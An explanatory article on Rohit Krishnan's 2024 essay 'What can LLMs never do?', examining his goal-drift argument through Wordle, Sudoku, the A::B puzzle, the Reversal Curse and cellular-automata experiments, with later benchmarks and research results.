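# "What can LLMs never do?": Rohit Krishnan's 2024 essay on the limits of language models

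## The essay and its argument

*What can LLMs never do?* is an essay on the limits of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Rohit Krishnan published it on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, on 23 April 2024. He describes simple tasks that the best models of the day failed, including the word game Wordle, small crossword-like grids of letters, and Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. He attributes the failures to what he calls goal drift, and concludes that a machine with general intelligence will need a different kind of network.

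Krishnan is an engineer and economist who has run a hedge fund and worked as a venture capitalist, according to his Freethink contributor profile. He told the newsletter Words That Matter that he named his blog after Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about self-reference and recursion.

When Krishnan wrote the essay, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were the leading models. Claude had taken first place in late March on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' ratings, and a new version of GPT-4 ranked first again by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024).

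### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often a whole word or a piece of one. Developers train it on a vast body of writing to predict the next token from the ones before it. Suppose someone types "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?" The network turns each token into a list of numbers and runs these lists through a fixed stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the software picks one, perhaps the pound sign. The software adds the pound sign to the text, and a second pass on the longer text yields "8". The network makes one pass for each token in its answer.

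Nearly all current models are transformers, a network design built around a component called attention. In each layer, attention scores the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. When the model computes the price of the pens, "twelve", "three" and "£2" should get large weights and "What do" very small ones.

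To produce "8" straight after the pound sign, the network has to divide twelve by three and double the result within the layers of a single pass. It can also write out the steps first: "Twelve pens make four sets of three. Four sets at £2 each cost £8." These written steps are called a chain of thought. They help because the network runs separate passes for each step, and because later passes can attend to the token "four" once it is in the text. In early 2024 users often had to ask for such steps in the prompt. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first widely available one, o1, in September 2024, five months after the essay.

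Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Krishnan tried this with cellular automata, the family of rule-driven grids that includes the Game of Life. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a place to run code.

### From easy failures to a new architecture

Krishnan begins by observing that whenever people named a problem that language models could not solve, newer models soon solved it. Yet models that could discuss quantum mechanics and write entire applications still failed at puzzles a child could solve. He had set out to find evaluations for the jobs that models would one day take on, but had trouble because a right answer may come from reasoning or from something similar in the training data. So he looked for tasks that are easy to set and mark but hard to do, and that require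 several dependent steps. He began with word grids, then tried Wordle and cellular automata. He also cites the Reversal Curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". Throughout the essay, he treats a model's mistakes as better evidence about it than its successes.

A model might fail at a task because of a gap in its training data, or because its network design cannot do the task whatever the data. Krishnan admits that people easily mistake a gap in the data for a flaw in the design, but he blames the design for the failures on his own tasks. He reasons that the rules of Wordle are surely in the training data, and that a cellular automaton can supply as many examples as anyone wants. The point about automata is stronger, since training data may include the rules of a game many times but hardly any worked examples of play.

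Krishnan begins his account of the design flaw with the forward pass. "Inference is always a single pass," he writes, referring to the running of a trained model. A model cannot stop midway, gather facts and revisit an earlier answer unless its training text spells out that process. In his view, adding the earlier conversation to the prompt changes little, because the next pass still starts from scratch. He contrasts a Turing machine, a theoretical model of a computer that uses a tape as its memory, with a transformer, which has to keep track of intermediate results in its internal states.

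This holds for a single token but less well for a whole answer. The worked solution to the pen problem takes about two dozen passes, and each pass after the first can use the output of the earlier ones. Krishnan acknowledges this elsewhere in the essay when he describes the model's own output as a scratch pad, but he thinks the model loses track of it very quickly.

Goal drift is a model's losing track of its task. Krishnan argues that as the text grows, attention is not precise enough to pick out what is relevant to the task, and errors appear at arbitrary points in the chain. He sees the same weakness behind prompt injection, where text inserted into a prompt makes a model drop its original instructions. The problem is worst for agents, because their work is one long chain of steps. He also calls attention static, but it isn't static in the ordinary sense, because the network computes new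 attention weights for every new token. Only the number of layers and the learned parameters stay fixed.

Krishnan admits that he can't explain why a model makes more mistakes as the number of steps grows: "I don't actually know, because it feels like this shouldn't happen." He uses "goal drift" both as a name for a pattern of errors and as a theory about attention, and most of his evidence supports the pattern rather than the theory.

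He thinks that chains of thought, second models that check the output, external memory and tools all reduce the problem. He expects developers to end up with linked systems that iterate, correct their own errors and store results outside the network, and he likes the idea of planning agents that direct more specialised ones. But he questions whether the model is doing the thinking when a prompt breaks a puzzle into steps, with a worked example of each, because the person who wrote the prompt has already supplied the method. The model may then do well on that puzzle but still be unable to generalise to cases unlike those in its training.

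Krishnan considers generalisation the hard part of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can match people across most intellectual work. He writes that larger models and newer designs such as Jamba will be faster and more reliable, but that to reach AGI "we need fundamental architectural improvements". He does not specify a new architecture. He quotes the software engineer Victor Taelin, who believed that attention is too rigid and that a more flexible design, still undiscovered, would probably reach AGI with much less training. Krishnan's comparison with early chess programs is in tension with his conclusion, since he notes that they relied on kludges such as hand-coded openings, which incremental improvement eventually overcame.

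### Four claims and the word "never"

Krishnan makes four claims, and any of them could be true even if the others are false. The simplest is that leading models failed certain tasks in April 2024. He reports his trials informally, mostly without saying how many he ran or how often the models failed, but anyone with access to the same models could repeat them. He then attributes the failures to attention losing its focus over many steps. Testing that explanation takes more than a list of failures. Someone has to change one thing at a time, for instance by giving the model separate letters instead of whole words, and see whether the errors go away.

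Krishnan's claim that the failures are permanent is a forecast. If the transformer architecture causes them, they should last as long as transformers do, and a later transformer that succeeds unaided would count against the claim. Krishnan also predicts that agents will stay unreliable without a great deal of outside support, and that AGI will need a new kind of network. Failures on puzzles are indirect evidence for either prediction. A model could fail at Wordle because its tokens hide the spelling of words, and still stick to its task through a long programming job. It could also have drifted in 2024 for exactly the reason Krishnan gives, and have stopped once developers trained it differently.

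Krishnan varies in how firmly he claims that these limits are permanent. He uses "never" in the title, but in the conclusion he describes problems that LLMs cannot solve "as they are today", those with long series of steps that depend on earlier states. He grants that a bigger model or more fine-tuning might be enough for an LLM to learn the automata, and that the next great model might show no drift, in which case he would want to compare its errors with the old ones. Elsewhere he is much firmer, writing that even an elaborate system of linked models "won't really be able to generalise beyond its training data".

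Of Krishnan's two verdicts, probably only the one on the puzzles should be read as limited to the models of his time. Testing later models can quickly settle whether they solve the puzzles, but generalisation is much harder to settle because people can always dispute whether a success really lay outside the training data.

Krishnan accepts many of the claims made for language models. He is "completely convinced" that they learn from their data, and he rejects descriptions of them as compressors or parrots. Within the range of the training data, he writes, "sufficiently scaled up statistics is indistinguishable from intelligence". He thinks developers can get close to an artificial scientist. He also sees no reason why the kind of work done by Devin, an early coding agent from Cognition Labs, could not spread to a substantial share of jobs over several years, though probably with specialist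 models for different jobs.

Krishnan's largest concession is that a model that cannot work through the Game of Life can write a program that does, which he says is all that matters. He believes that if developers can train a model to recognise when a task calls for a program, it "becomes close to AGI". This view is hard to reconcile with the call for a new architecture, because a transformer connected to an ordinary computer would meet that description once it learned when to use the computer, with no change to the network's design.

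Krishnan later drew the distinction more clearly in the comments under the essay on Strange Loop Canon. Ten months after publication, a reader pointed out that models could generate a script for the Game of Life. Krishnan replied that they obviously could, but he had wanted to know whether they could run the game without one, because that would reveal something about attention. His tests are therefore about the network by itself, while his forecast for agents is about a network with tools and memory, which may work well even where the network alone does badly.

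### Early reception

The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in a post also titled *What can LLMs never do?*, calling it "interesting throughout". He wrote that he and Krishnan were both interested in what language models cannot do and why. He quoted the passage on goal drift and Krishnan's claim that the models have "incredible intuition but limited intelligence".

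Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, disagreed about the essay. Some thought it confirmed that language models were a dead end. One former optimist argued that developers could surely train a model to excel at Wordle, but that it would fail at the next clever word game until they retrained it, whereas a person would adapt at once. Another compared a language model to a cortex in a jar, which would never become a whole brain however much it grew. Both were more pessimistic than Krishnan, whose hopes for linked agents and program-writing rest on language models.

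Others objected to the word "never". One reader was surprised that anybody still made such claims, since the essay itself recounts how a similar one by Taelin, with a $10,000 prize attached, was disproved within a day. Another wanted "yet" added to the title. A more technical objection was that present failures cannot establish a "never". That requires a mathematical result about which problems a transformer can compute at all, and theorists have been working on such results. Another complaint was that the prediction's scope is unclear, because nobody can say in advance which future systems will count as large language models.

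Readers also disagreed from the start about what caused the failures. When Hacker News commenters discussed running a model in a loop that carries its own notes from one call to the next, Krishnan replied that he had tried something like it for Wordle and it was still not enough. A commenter on Strange Loop Canon thought that the lack of reliable storage, even for a few variables, explained the failures without goal drift. Several people on Hacker News suspected a simpler problem with Wordle, which is that a model receives a five-letter word as one or two tokens and so does not get the individual letters the game depends on.

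## Word puzzles, a symbol puzzle and the Reversal Curse

Krishnan began with word grids, squares of letters in which every row and column spells a word. CAT, ARE and TEN make a 3×3 grid, because the columns also read CAT, ARE and TEN. He asked models for grids of that size, then for 4×4 and 5×5. He wanted a test that was easy to set and mark, and anyone can ask for a grid in one sentence and check it against a dictionary. Filling in a grid is harder, because every letter belongs to two words and a change that fixes a row can break a column.

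He went on to Wordle and Sudoku. A Wordle player has six guesses to find a five-letter word. After each guess, the game marks each letter green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it is not in the word. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9×9 grid so that no digit appears twice in any row, column or 3×3 box.

*What can LLMs never do?* reports that all the leading models failed. When Krishnan gave a model its previous answer and asked again, it often wrote a whole new answer, where a person would have erased one letter. The essay gives no success rates but links to a code repository called LOOP-Evals. Krishnan later wrote on his blog that OpenAI's models had done best and Anthropic's and Meta's had struggled, but none had solved the puzzles completely. Some answers presented strings such as FLLED as real words. He added that newer reasoning models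 were doing much better by the time of the blog post, again without giving figures.

### Letters or steps

According to Krishnan, each move in these puzzles requires both memory and computation. A Wordle player has to remember all the earlier clues and work out which words still fit them. He argues that a transformer cannot do this within its fixed number of layers.

The rival explanation is tokenisation, which Hacker News readers suspected from the start. *WORDLE Arena for LLMs*, a website on which models play the daily puzzle, gives the example of MOGUL, which a model may receive as two tokens, MOG and UL. The numbers that stand for those tokens encode meaning rather than spelling, so the model can talk fluently about Wordle strategy while reusing letters that the game has excluded. Krishnan rejected this explanation because the models still failed when he put spaces between the letters.

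Spaces are only a partial test, though. They help a model read a guess and its colours, but to choose its next guess, the model still has to come up with a word with, say, an R in second place and no E, and it learned nearly all its words in the usual chunks.

Puzzles without letters distinguish the explanations better. If hidden spelling is the main problem, models should cope with a similar game played with colours or digits. If they cannot combine memory with computation, they should fail at that game too, and more often as the number of clues grows. *MastermindEval* (2025) describes such a test, based on the game Mastermind, in which a player works out a secret code from hints about each guess. Even GPT-4o, a successor to the GPT-4 of the essay, solved almost none of the codes that took four rounds of hints to identify. Sudoku doesn't involve spelling either, so tokenisation cannot account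 for the failures there.

A reader's game with the Chinese model DeepSeek, described in the comments on Strange Loop Canon, shows how hard it is to diagnose a single Wordle error. DeepSeek found "color" in three guesses and then failed on "vivid". Its guess "moldy" showed that the word contains a D, but not in fourth place. DeepSeek instead ruled out fifth place, where the D belongs. When the reader asked where the D is in "moldy", DeepSeek correctly answered that it is fourth, but continued to rule out fifth place. It could evidently spell the word when asked, so an inability to see individual letters does not explain why the mistake persisted. It may explain how the mistake began, if the model misplaced the D when it first processed the clue.

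Another test suggests that models have more access to spelling than the tokenisation argument implies. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to find words that use only the letters in a given set. They never used a forbidden letter, but they missed many of the valid words. As word length increased, the performance of small models fell by a factor of up to 71, compared with 1.3 for people. These results fit a milder version of the tokenisation argument, in which a model knows how a word is spelt once it has the word but can't easily search for words by their spelling.

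Both explanations are probably right for the models of 2024. Tokenisation made the word games harder for them than they look to a person, and the models were also poor at combining clues from several rounds, whatever symbols the puzzle used.

### Wordle and Sudoku since the essay

The clearest later results on Wordle come from *SnorkelWordle*, a benchmark by Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Each model played 100 games with six guesses per game. Snorkel AI chose only rare target words, based on their frequency in Google's collection of scanned books, so that a model could not do well by guessing common answers.

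| Model | Games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% |
| o3 | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% |
| o3-mini | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85.6% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% |
| Kimi-K2 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2% |

Snorkel AI never listed GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, so we can't tell from its table how far the essay's models fell short. Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark, which has no scores for 2026 models. The results are still enough to refute a claim that LLMs can never solve Wordle, because the top models are transformers that read ordinary tokens.

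The most useful comparison is between two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi-K2 won 54% of its games, while its reasoning version, Kimi-K2-Thinking, won 85%. The improvement did not require a new kind of network. A sample game on an older Snorkel AI page shows how a model can use written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 opened with "slate", then wrote a separate line for each letter saying what its colour implied. By the fourth turn it had worked out that the first four letters were A, R, T and S, and it checked "artsy" letter by letter before guessing it correctly.

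*WORDLE Arena for LLMs* credits such spelling-out with closing most of the gap caused by tokenisation. The same lines also give the models what Krishnan thought they lacked, a place to store clues for later passes. Because spelling-out addresses both problems, the scores can't show which explanation was right in 2024. Developers can also train models to spell. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones as it improved. It did better, even on the longest words, than a model that had practised on all lengths from the start.

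*Winning Isn't Reasoning* (Scroggins, Yamoah and Dorley, 2026) compared language models with classical Wordle strategies over more than 5,400 games. One of those strategies picks each guess for the value of the information it should provide. The models' win rates were competitive, but the models usually took longer to close in on the answer and narrowed down the possibilities less reliably. This gives some support to Krishnan's suspicion that a right answer can come from a weak method, though that is a much smaller complaint than his original one, that the models could not play at all.

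Results also depend heavily on how a model receives the game. Shekkizhar and Cosentino (2025), in *AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*, had OpenAI's computer-using agent play on the New York Times website, working from screenshots and typing its guesses. It won 5.36% of about 200 games. The agent mostly misread the colours. It reported a whole row correctly 42% of the time after the first guess and 6% after the fifth. It often mistook grey tiles for yellow or green, and sometimes wrongly concluded that it had won. Accuracy may have fallen because the grid was filling up with tiles, though the decline also looks like goal drift. Shekkizhar and Cosentino suspect that the software cut each screenshot into four squares that met near the middle of the grid, where the agent made most of its errors. They take the result as a reason to doubt transformers in general, but o3 won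 more than nine games in ten in SnorkelWordle, where the feedback comes as text.

Some models still struggle with games that require a search by meaning. In *WordPolo*, McDonald and Emami (2026) asked models to find an unknown word using only a score for how close in meaning each guess was. Success rates ran from 4% to 62%. Spelling plays no part in this game, so it can't explain why the weaker models had trouble using the feedback. They also found that reasoning models sometimes thought too little and sometimes too much, and that models made real progress towards the word in many of the games they failed.

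Sudoku has remained difficult for models for longer than Wordle. Stojanovski and colleagues tested models on more than 100 kinds of automatically generated problems. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 63.5% overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length, scored 40.3%. But in the games category, which includes Sudoku, even the strongest models scored below 50%. Results were more favourable on *TextGames* (2025), a set of eight text puzzles at three levels of difficulty. Ordinary models coped with the easy and medium levels but struggled at the hard one, while o3-mini did well at all three.

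A Japanese comparison from 2026 is better evidence for Krishnan's view. Karasawa and Ichikawa, in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), used harder puzzles than the computer-generated ones common in earlier tests, many of which can be solved by simple elimination. Recent language models did poorly, while the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network that repeatedly passes its internal state through itself, solved a high proportion. Krishnan found this sort of internal iteration missing from transformers. However, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is specialized, and its success at Sudoku is little evidence of whether such a design would work as a general-purpose model. Karasawa and Ichikawa also point out that a language model can solve Sudoku if it may run code, which Krishnan would accept as a solution for practical purposes.

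### The A::B puzzle

In April 2024, shortly before the essay appeared, Victor Taelin had made his own "never" claim about a puzzle with no words in it. As Taelin's *GPTs dumb* sets it out, the A::B puzzle has four tokens, A#, #A, B# and #B. (These are symbols in the puzzle, which a language model may split up differently when it reads them.) The position of the # shows which way a token faces. Whenever two neighbours face each other, the player applies one of four rules:

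- A# #A disappears.
- B# #B disappears.
- A# #B becomes #B A#.
- B# #A becomes #A B#.

Matching letters cancel, and different letters swap places. The player continues until no two neighbours face each other. Taelin's example takes three steps.

| Tokens | What happens next |
|---|---|
| B# A# #B #A B# | A# and #B change places |
| B# #B A# #A B# | B# and #B disappear |
| A# #A B# | A# and #A disappear |
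| B# | Nothing is left to do |

Taelin's original post set a puzzle of seven tokens and declared that GPTs would never solve it, though most children could do so in a minute. The text of the post survives in *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. People soon got models to solve the puzzle. In *A::B Prompting Challenge*, Taelin conceded that the statement was "absolutely wrong" for seven tokens and said the puzzle had been only an example. He offered $10,000 for a prompt that solved random 12-token puzzles at least 90% of the time. Prompts could be up to 8,000 tokens long and the model's replies up to 32,000, but entrants could not fine-tune a model or let it run code.

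*Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, a newsletter reposted by xAGI Labs, reports that success rates rose from 10% to over 90% within 48 hours. An X user called Bob won the challenge, though according to Krishnan's essay the win came within a day. In a side contest for the cheapest solution, one entrant ran Claude 3 on twelve puzzles for $2.76, using about 9,000 input tokens per puzzle.

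The models that had failed could do the task with better instructions, though one commenter on Manifold called the winning prompt "comically long and verbose". This counts against Krishnan's explanation as well as Taelin's forecast, because the 12-token puzzles needed up to 24 steps, each depending on the one before. A model whose attention inevitably wandered should not have solved them nine times in ten. But Krishnan's doubt about prompts that supply the method still applies, because the result doesn't show whether the models could have found the procedure themselves.

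Tokenisation may have contributed here too. Another Manifold user replaced the four tokens with the letters A, B, C and D, added some instructions, and found that GPT-4 made only one mistake. This is weak evidence, because it was a single trial that changed two things.

Taelin remained confident in his larger claim, that no GPT would ever solve a 20-token puzzle without running code, even though such a puzzle takes at most 100 operations. A later success would be harder to interpret than one in 2024. The *Reasoning Gym* library contains a task called "ab", apparently the same puzzle, in lengths of 10 and 25 tokens, and developers can use it to generate as many training examples as they like. If a model has practised on thousands of A::B puzzles, solving another doesn't show that it can learn a new system from a short description, which is what Taelin wanted to test.

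### The Reversal Curse

Krishnan also cites the Reversal Curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. In his example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" does not automatically learn to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" It may be no more likely to give her name than a random one.

This happens because the network learns by predicting the next token. Training on this sentence adjusts it to produce "the first woman to travel to space" after Tereshkova's name, but not to produce her name after the description. The network may need to see the fact written in both orders, though a person who learns it can usually use it in either direction.

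The curse therefore concerns facts that a model has stored in its parameters. If a user pastes the sentence about Tereshkova into the prompt and then asks who the first woman in space was, the model can answer easily, because attention gives it access to the name and the description together. A search tool that finds the right page has the same effect. A reasoning model can also list women who have flown in space, retrieve stored facts about each, and stop at the one who fits. This works only if the list includes the right name, which is likely for a famous astronaut but much less likely for an obscure person.

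Famous facts also make poor tests of the Reversal Curse. Many sentences on the internet name Tereshkova after describing her flight, so a model trained on them can answer without reversing anything. A test has to use facts that appear in the training data in only one order, such as invented biographies added by fine-tuning.

Krishnan writes that the best models still had the Reversal Curse, and he treats it as another sign that they do not generalise. It is probably the most direct evidence about generalisation he offers, since the model has the fact and fails to draw the simplest consequence from it. It gives little support to his theory of goal drift, because the question about Tereshkova is one short sentence with a one-name answer and doesn't require a long chain of steps during which a model could drift from its goal.

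## Cellular automata, and whether a model learns the rule

A model's failure at Wordle could always be due to gaps or oddities in its training data, so Krishnan looked for a task that ruled out this explanation. He chose cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The rule is exact and can generate unlimited training examples. He also had a more ambitious reason. Some automata can carry out any computation, so if a transformer could run one reliably, he thought he might connect several into something like a general-purpose computer.

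In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a single row and each is either 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its present value and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. (For the patterns from 111 down to 000 the results are 01011010, which is 90 in binary.) Here are two steps on a row of seven cells, with everything beyond the ends counting as 0:

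| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 |

In the first step, the cells on either side of the 1 each have one neighbour that is 1, so they become 1. The middle cell has no neighbour that is 1, so it becomes 0. In the second step, the middle cell has a 1 on both sides, so it stays at 0.

Conway's Game of Life uses a two-dimensional grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next generation.

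### Krishnan's experiments

Krishnan fine-tuned a GPT model on Rule 28, then on Rules 90 and 110, using rows of 32 cells. According to *What can LLMs never do?*, the model learned them only after he removed labels such as "Initial state" and left only binary digits. It failed on rows of 64 or 96 cells. He concluded that it had learned the examples he showed it, not the few underlying rules. It never learned the Game of Life, even on an 8×8 grid.

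He then trained small transformers on Life from scratch. He tried smaller grids, different training settings, and separate row and column positions. He also added convolutional layers, which process each cell together with its neighbours, and fed the previous output back in as a kind of memory. None of this worked, and the small networks also failed when he went back to elementary automata.

He seems to include Rule 0 among these failures. Rule 0 turns every cell to 0 whatever the row contains, so a network only has to learn to write zeros. If it fails, the most likely cause is the training code. Krishnan also reports that his small transformer could not learn even a simple equation until he added tokens to mark the start and end of each sequence, which supports this explanation. He doesn't say how many examples he used, how many grids he tested or what share of cells the networks got right.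 He asked readers to solve the problem or explain it.

The fine-tuned model had trouble with longer rows, whereas a person who has learned Rule 90 can apply it to a row of any length. If every training example has 32 cells, the model gets no practice at finding the neighbours of the fiftieth cell. Tokenisation may have made this harder. OpenAI's models at the time processed long numbers in chunks of up to three digits, so if Krishnan wrote his rows as unbroken strings, the model didn't receive one token per cell.

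### Transformers that learned Life

About three months after the essay, a blog post called *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life* described a transformer that learned to run the game, which Krishnan's could not. It had one attention layer with a single head, followed by one ordinary layer, and was trained on randomly generated grids. Its author stopped training once the network had predicted 1,024 batches in a row perfectly and could run 100 games for 100 steps each without an error.

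The author also looked inside the network. The attention layer had learned to give each cell the average of the 3×3 block around it, which amounts to counting its live neighbours. The next layer used that count and the cell's present state to determine whether the cell would live. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal values could recover both the count and the state. A Hacker News commenter correctly objected that a run of correct games doesn't prove mathematically that the network computes the rule, but the games and the internal evidence together make any other explanation far-fetched.

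Like Krishnan's fine-tuned model, the network fails on inputs larger than those it was trained on. It learned a separate position for every cell, and the largest grid on which training succeeded was 16×16. A network can therefore compute the exact rule on its own grid and still fail on a bigger one, because it hasn't learned which cells are neighbours there. Krishnan took his model's failure on longer rows as evidence that it hadn't learned the rule, but the failure doesn't show that.

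*LifeGPT* (Berkovich and Buehler, 2024) trained a larger, 12-layer transformer on a 32×32 grid whose edges wrap round. Each of the 10,000 training examples paired a starting grid with its next generation, both written as text with one token per cell. The model predicted at least 99.9% of tokens correctly.

The choice of starting grids mattered a great deal, because even unlimited training data help little if they all look alike. When Berkovich and Buehler filled the training grids by coin flips, so that about half the cells were alive, accuracy on some sparser grids fell below 80%. When the training grids ranged from empty to full, accuracy was perfect on nearly every test, although another training setting also differed between the two versions. Krishnan doesn't say how he generated his grids.

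To run longer games, Berkovich and Buehler fed each predicted grid back into the model. Seven of ten games matched the true game throughout. In the other three, the model mispredicted one or two cells, and the errors spread across the grid. Berkovich and Buehler concluded that LifeGPT approximates the rule extremely well but does not reproduce it exactly. LifeGPT's results fit Krishnan's suspicion that a network may learn "some simulacrum of that rule".

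Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, explain why 99.9% accuracy per cell is less impressive than it sounds. They counted a run as a success only if all 512 cells in eight successive 8×8 grids were right. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would fail about two runs in five.

Guo and Liu also found that success can depend on how a network represents position. A grid written as text becomes one long line, in which a cell's upper and lower neighbours are far from it. With a one-dimensional version of rotary positions, the method most language models use, a two-layer transformer completed only 39.1% of Life runs, and 95% of its errors were in cells on the border. When Guo and Liu switched to row and column positions and changed nothing else, the success rate rose to 100%. Krishnan had also given his small transformers row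 and column positions, but they still failed, so position was probably not their only problem.

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to repeating Krishnan's fine-tuning experiment. It compares how many examples a language model and a video-generating model each need to reach 90% accuracy. The two needed about the same number to learn elementary automata, but the language model needed far more for Life and similar two-dimensional games. This is what one would expect if flattening the grid into text causes much of the difficulty.

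### Inferring an unfamiliar rule

A network trained only on Life doesn't need to work out what the rule is. Guo and Liu's harder test used 262,144 possible rules, half for training and half held back. The network was given eight grids produced by a held-back rule and had to predict the next eight. To predict a cell's next state, it had to find an earlier cell with the same state and number of live neighbours, and copy what happened to that cell next.

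| Transformer | Rules used in training | Unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| 4 layers | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| 8 layers | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| 2 layers, with each cell's previous neighbourhood added | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The success rates for familiar and unfamiliar rules are almost the same, so the networks were inferring the rule from the grids they were given, not recalling it from training. They were also unreliable. Adding layers did not consistently help, and at the two largest sizes, the network never learned to use the evidence in one training run out of three. The remedy was to attach a copy of each cell's neighbourhood one step earlier to the cell's token, so that each situation appeared next to its outcome. Guo and Liu say that such built-in structure improves reliability but not capability.

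This is a more precise version of Krishnan's complaint. Ordinary transformers can infer a simple rule from examples, but training doesn't reliably teach them to. The fix changed only the information that reached the attention layers, a much smaller change than the new architecture he called for.

### What one pass can compute

These experiments refute the claim that transformers can't learn Life. They don't settle whether a general chat model can run it without writing out any steps, because all the successful networks were small and built for the purpose, and the fine-tuned language model had been trained on the task.

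The reader who told Krishnan that models could write a script for Life also linked to the one-layer transformer and said that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, could run Life in an ordinary chat. Krishnan replied that someone called Lewis had already got Claude 3 Opus to run elementary automata using only chain of thought. Krishnan was asking whether a model could do it unaided, but he didn't say whether written steps count as aid.

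If Krishnan only meant to rule out scripts, Lewis had largely answered him by the time the essay appeared, and R1 did so for Life. If he also meant to rule out written steps, the one-layer transformer is the better answer, because it computes a generation with a single attention layer. Whether general training produces such a circuit in a chat model remains an open question.

Computing many generations in a single forward pass is harder because each generation depends on the one before, and the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can compute. Some rules have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell's value after four steps depends only on the two cells four places to its left and right, and it is 1 if exactly one of them started as 1. Berkovich and Buehler discuss a conjecture that, for most automata, no method predicts a distant state faster than running every step.

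Guo and Liu found this limit in a different kind of network, an eight-layer convolutional one that generated Life grids. It completed 99.9% of runs when each pass advanced the game by one generation, and 99.1% when each pass advanced it by two. At four generations per pass, it failed on most runs.

Having the model write out its intermediate steps removes the limit, because the depth of the calculation then grows with the length of the text. Krishnan acknowledged that this worked if the user "atomised" the input and made the model proceed token by token. He considered it a workaround because the model's attention would drift without such precision.

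Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed how far such a workaround can go. They started from a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols that can imitate any other Turing machine. They translated it into a Lag system, a set of rules that operate on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. The string acts as a rotating queue, so a system that reads only the front eventually reaches everything in its memory.

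Schuurmans and colleagues put all 2,027 rules of their system into a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, set the model to always give the same answer to the same input, and checked each rule. The model applied them all correctly. With this prompt and as many steps as it needs, it can therefore carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, including any cellular automaton.

In this construction the text serves as the tape that Krishnan found missing from transformers. The model cannot lose track of a long calculation, because each call gives it only the rules and two symbols. But software outside the model has to move the window along the string and append each answer, which an ordinary chat program does not do in this way. The method is also very slow. On a string of ten symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one place to the right typically takes 840 steps. The result rules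 out the claim that language models can never perform some class of computation however many steps they write, but it gives no reason to expect a model to choose the right steps by itself.

### Epicycles

In November 2025 Krishnan restated his wider argument in the essay *Epicycles All the Way Down*. Epicycles were the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the positions of the planets. The predictions were good, though the planets do not move that way. A newsletter article, *Harvard and MIT Study*, similarly contrasts Kepler, who found patterns in the planets' paths, with Newton, who derived those patterns from laws of motion and gravity.

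Krishnan told a reader in the comments that language models mainly learn patterns, and that this makes them more useful than anyone expected. He said they still make silly mistakes because they don't learn the "underlying generators", the processes that produce the patterns. With enough data they learn the principles behind some things, but not robustly. Learning to reason helps, though he thinks the reasoning they learn has the same flaw.

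This is more cautious than the 2024 essay's conclusion about generalisation, and better supported by the experiments on automata. The one-layer transformer learned the rule that generates Life. LifeGPT learned to imitate Life very well, and Guo and Liu's networks learned to infer rules in some training runs but not in others.

The reader was not persuaded by the comparison with astronomy. People believed in epicycles for well over a thousand years, so a model that comes up with something similar may be reasoning much as people do. The reader also doubted that most phenomena have a single generator, since even the law of gravity is incomplete. Krishnan replied that enough phenomena do have one for it to matter.

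Hacker News readers discussed the essay in April 2026. One criticised an example in which the recovered equation for a force contained arbitrary decimal numbers. The reader argued that a penalty for complexity would have excluded them, so the fault may lie in the method of extracting the formula. The same reader thought chess was an unfair test because a language model has probably seen few games of optimal play. Another called the essay outdated after only five months. A third pointed to Erdős problem 1196, which experts had worked on for years and which language models had just solved in several ways without human help.

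### Two mathematical results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether models can go beyond their training data, since nobody has written the answers down. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for any arrangement of points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. Since the model found the argument and people checked it, the credit for the discovery fairly clearly belongs to the model.

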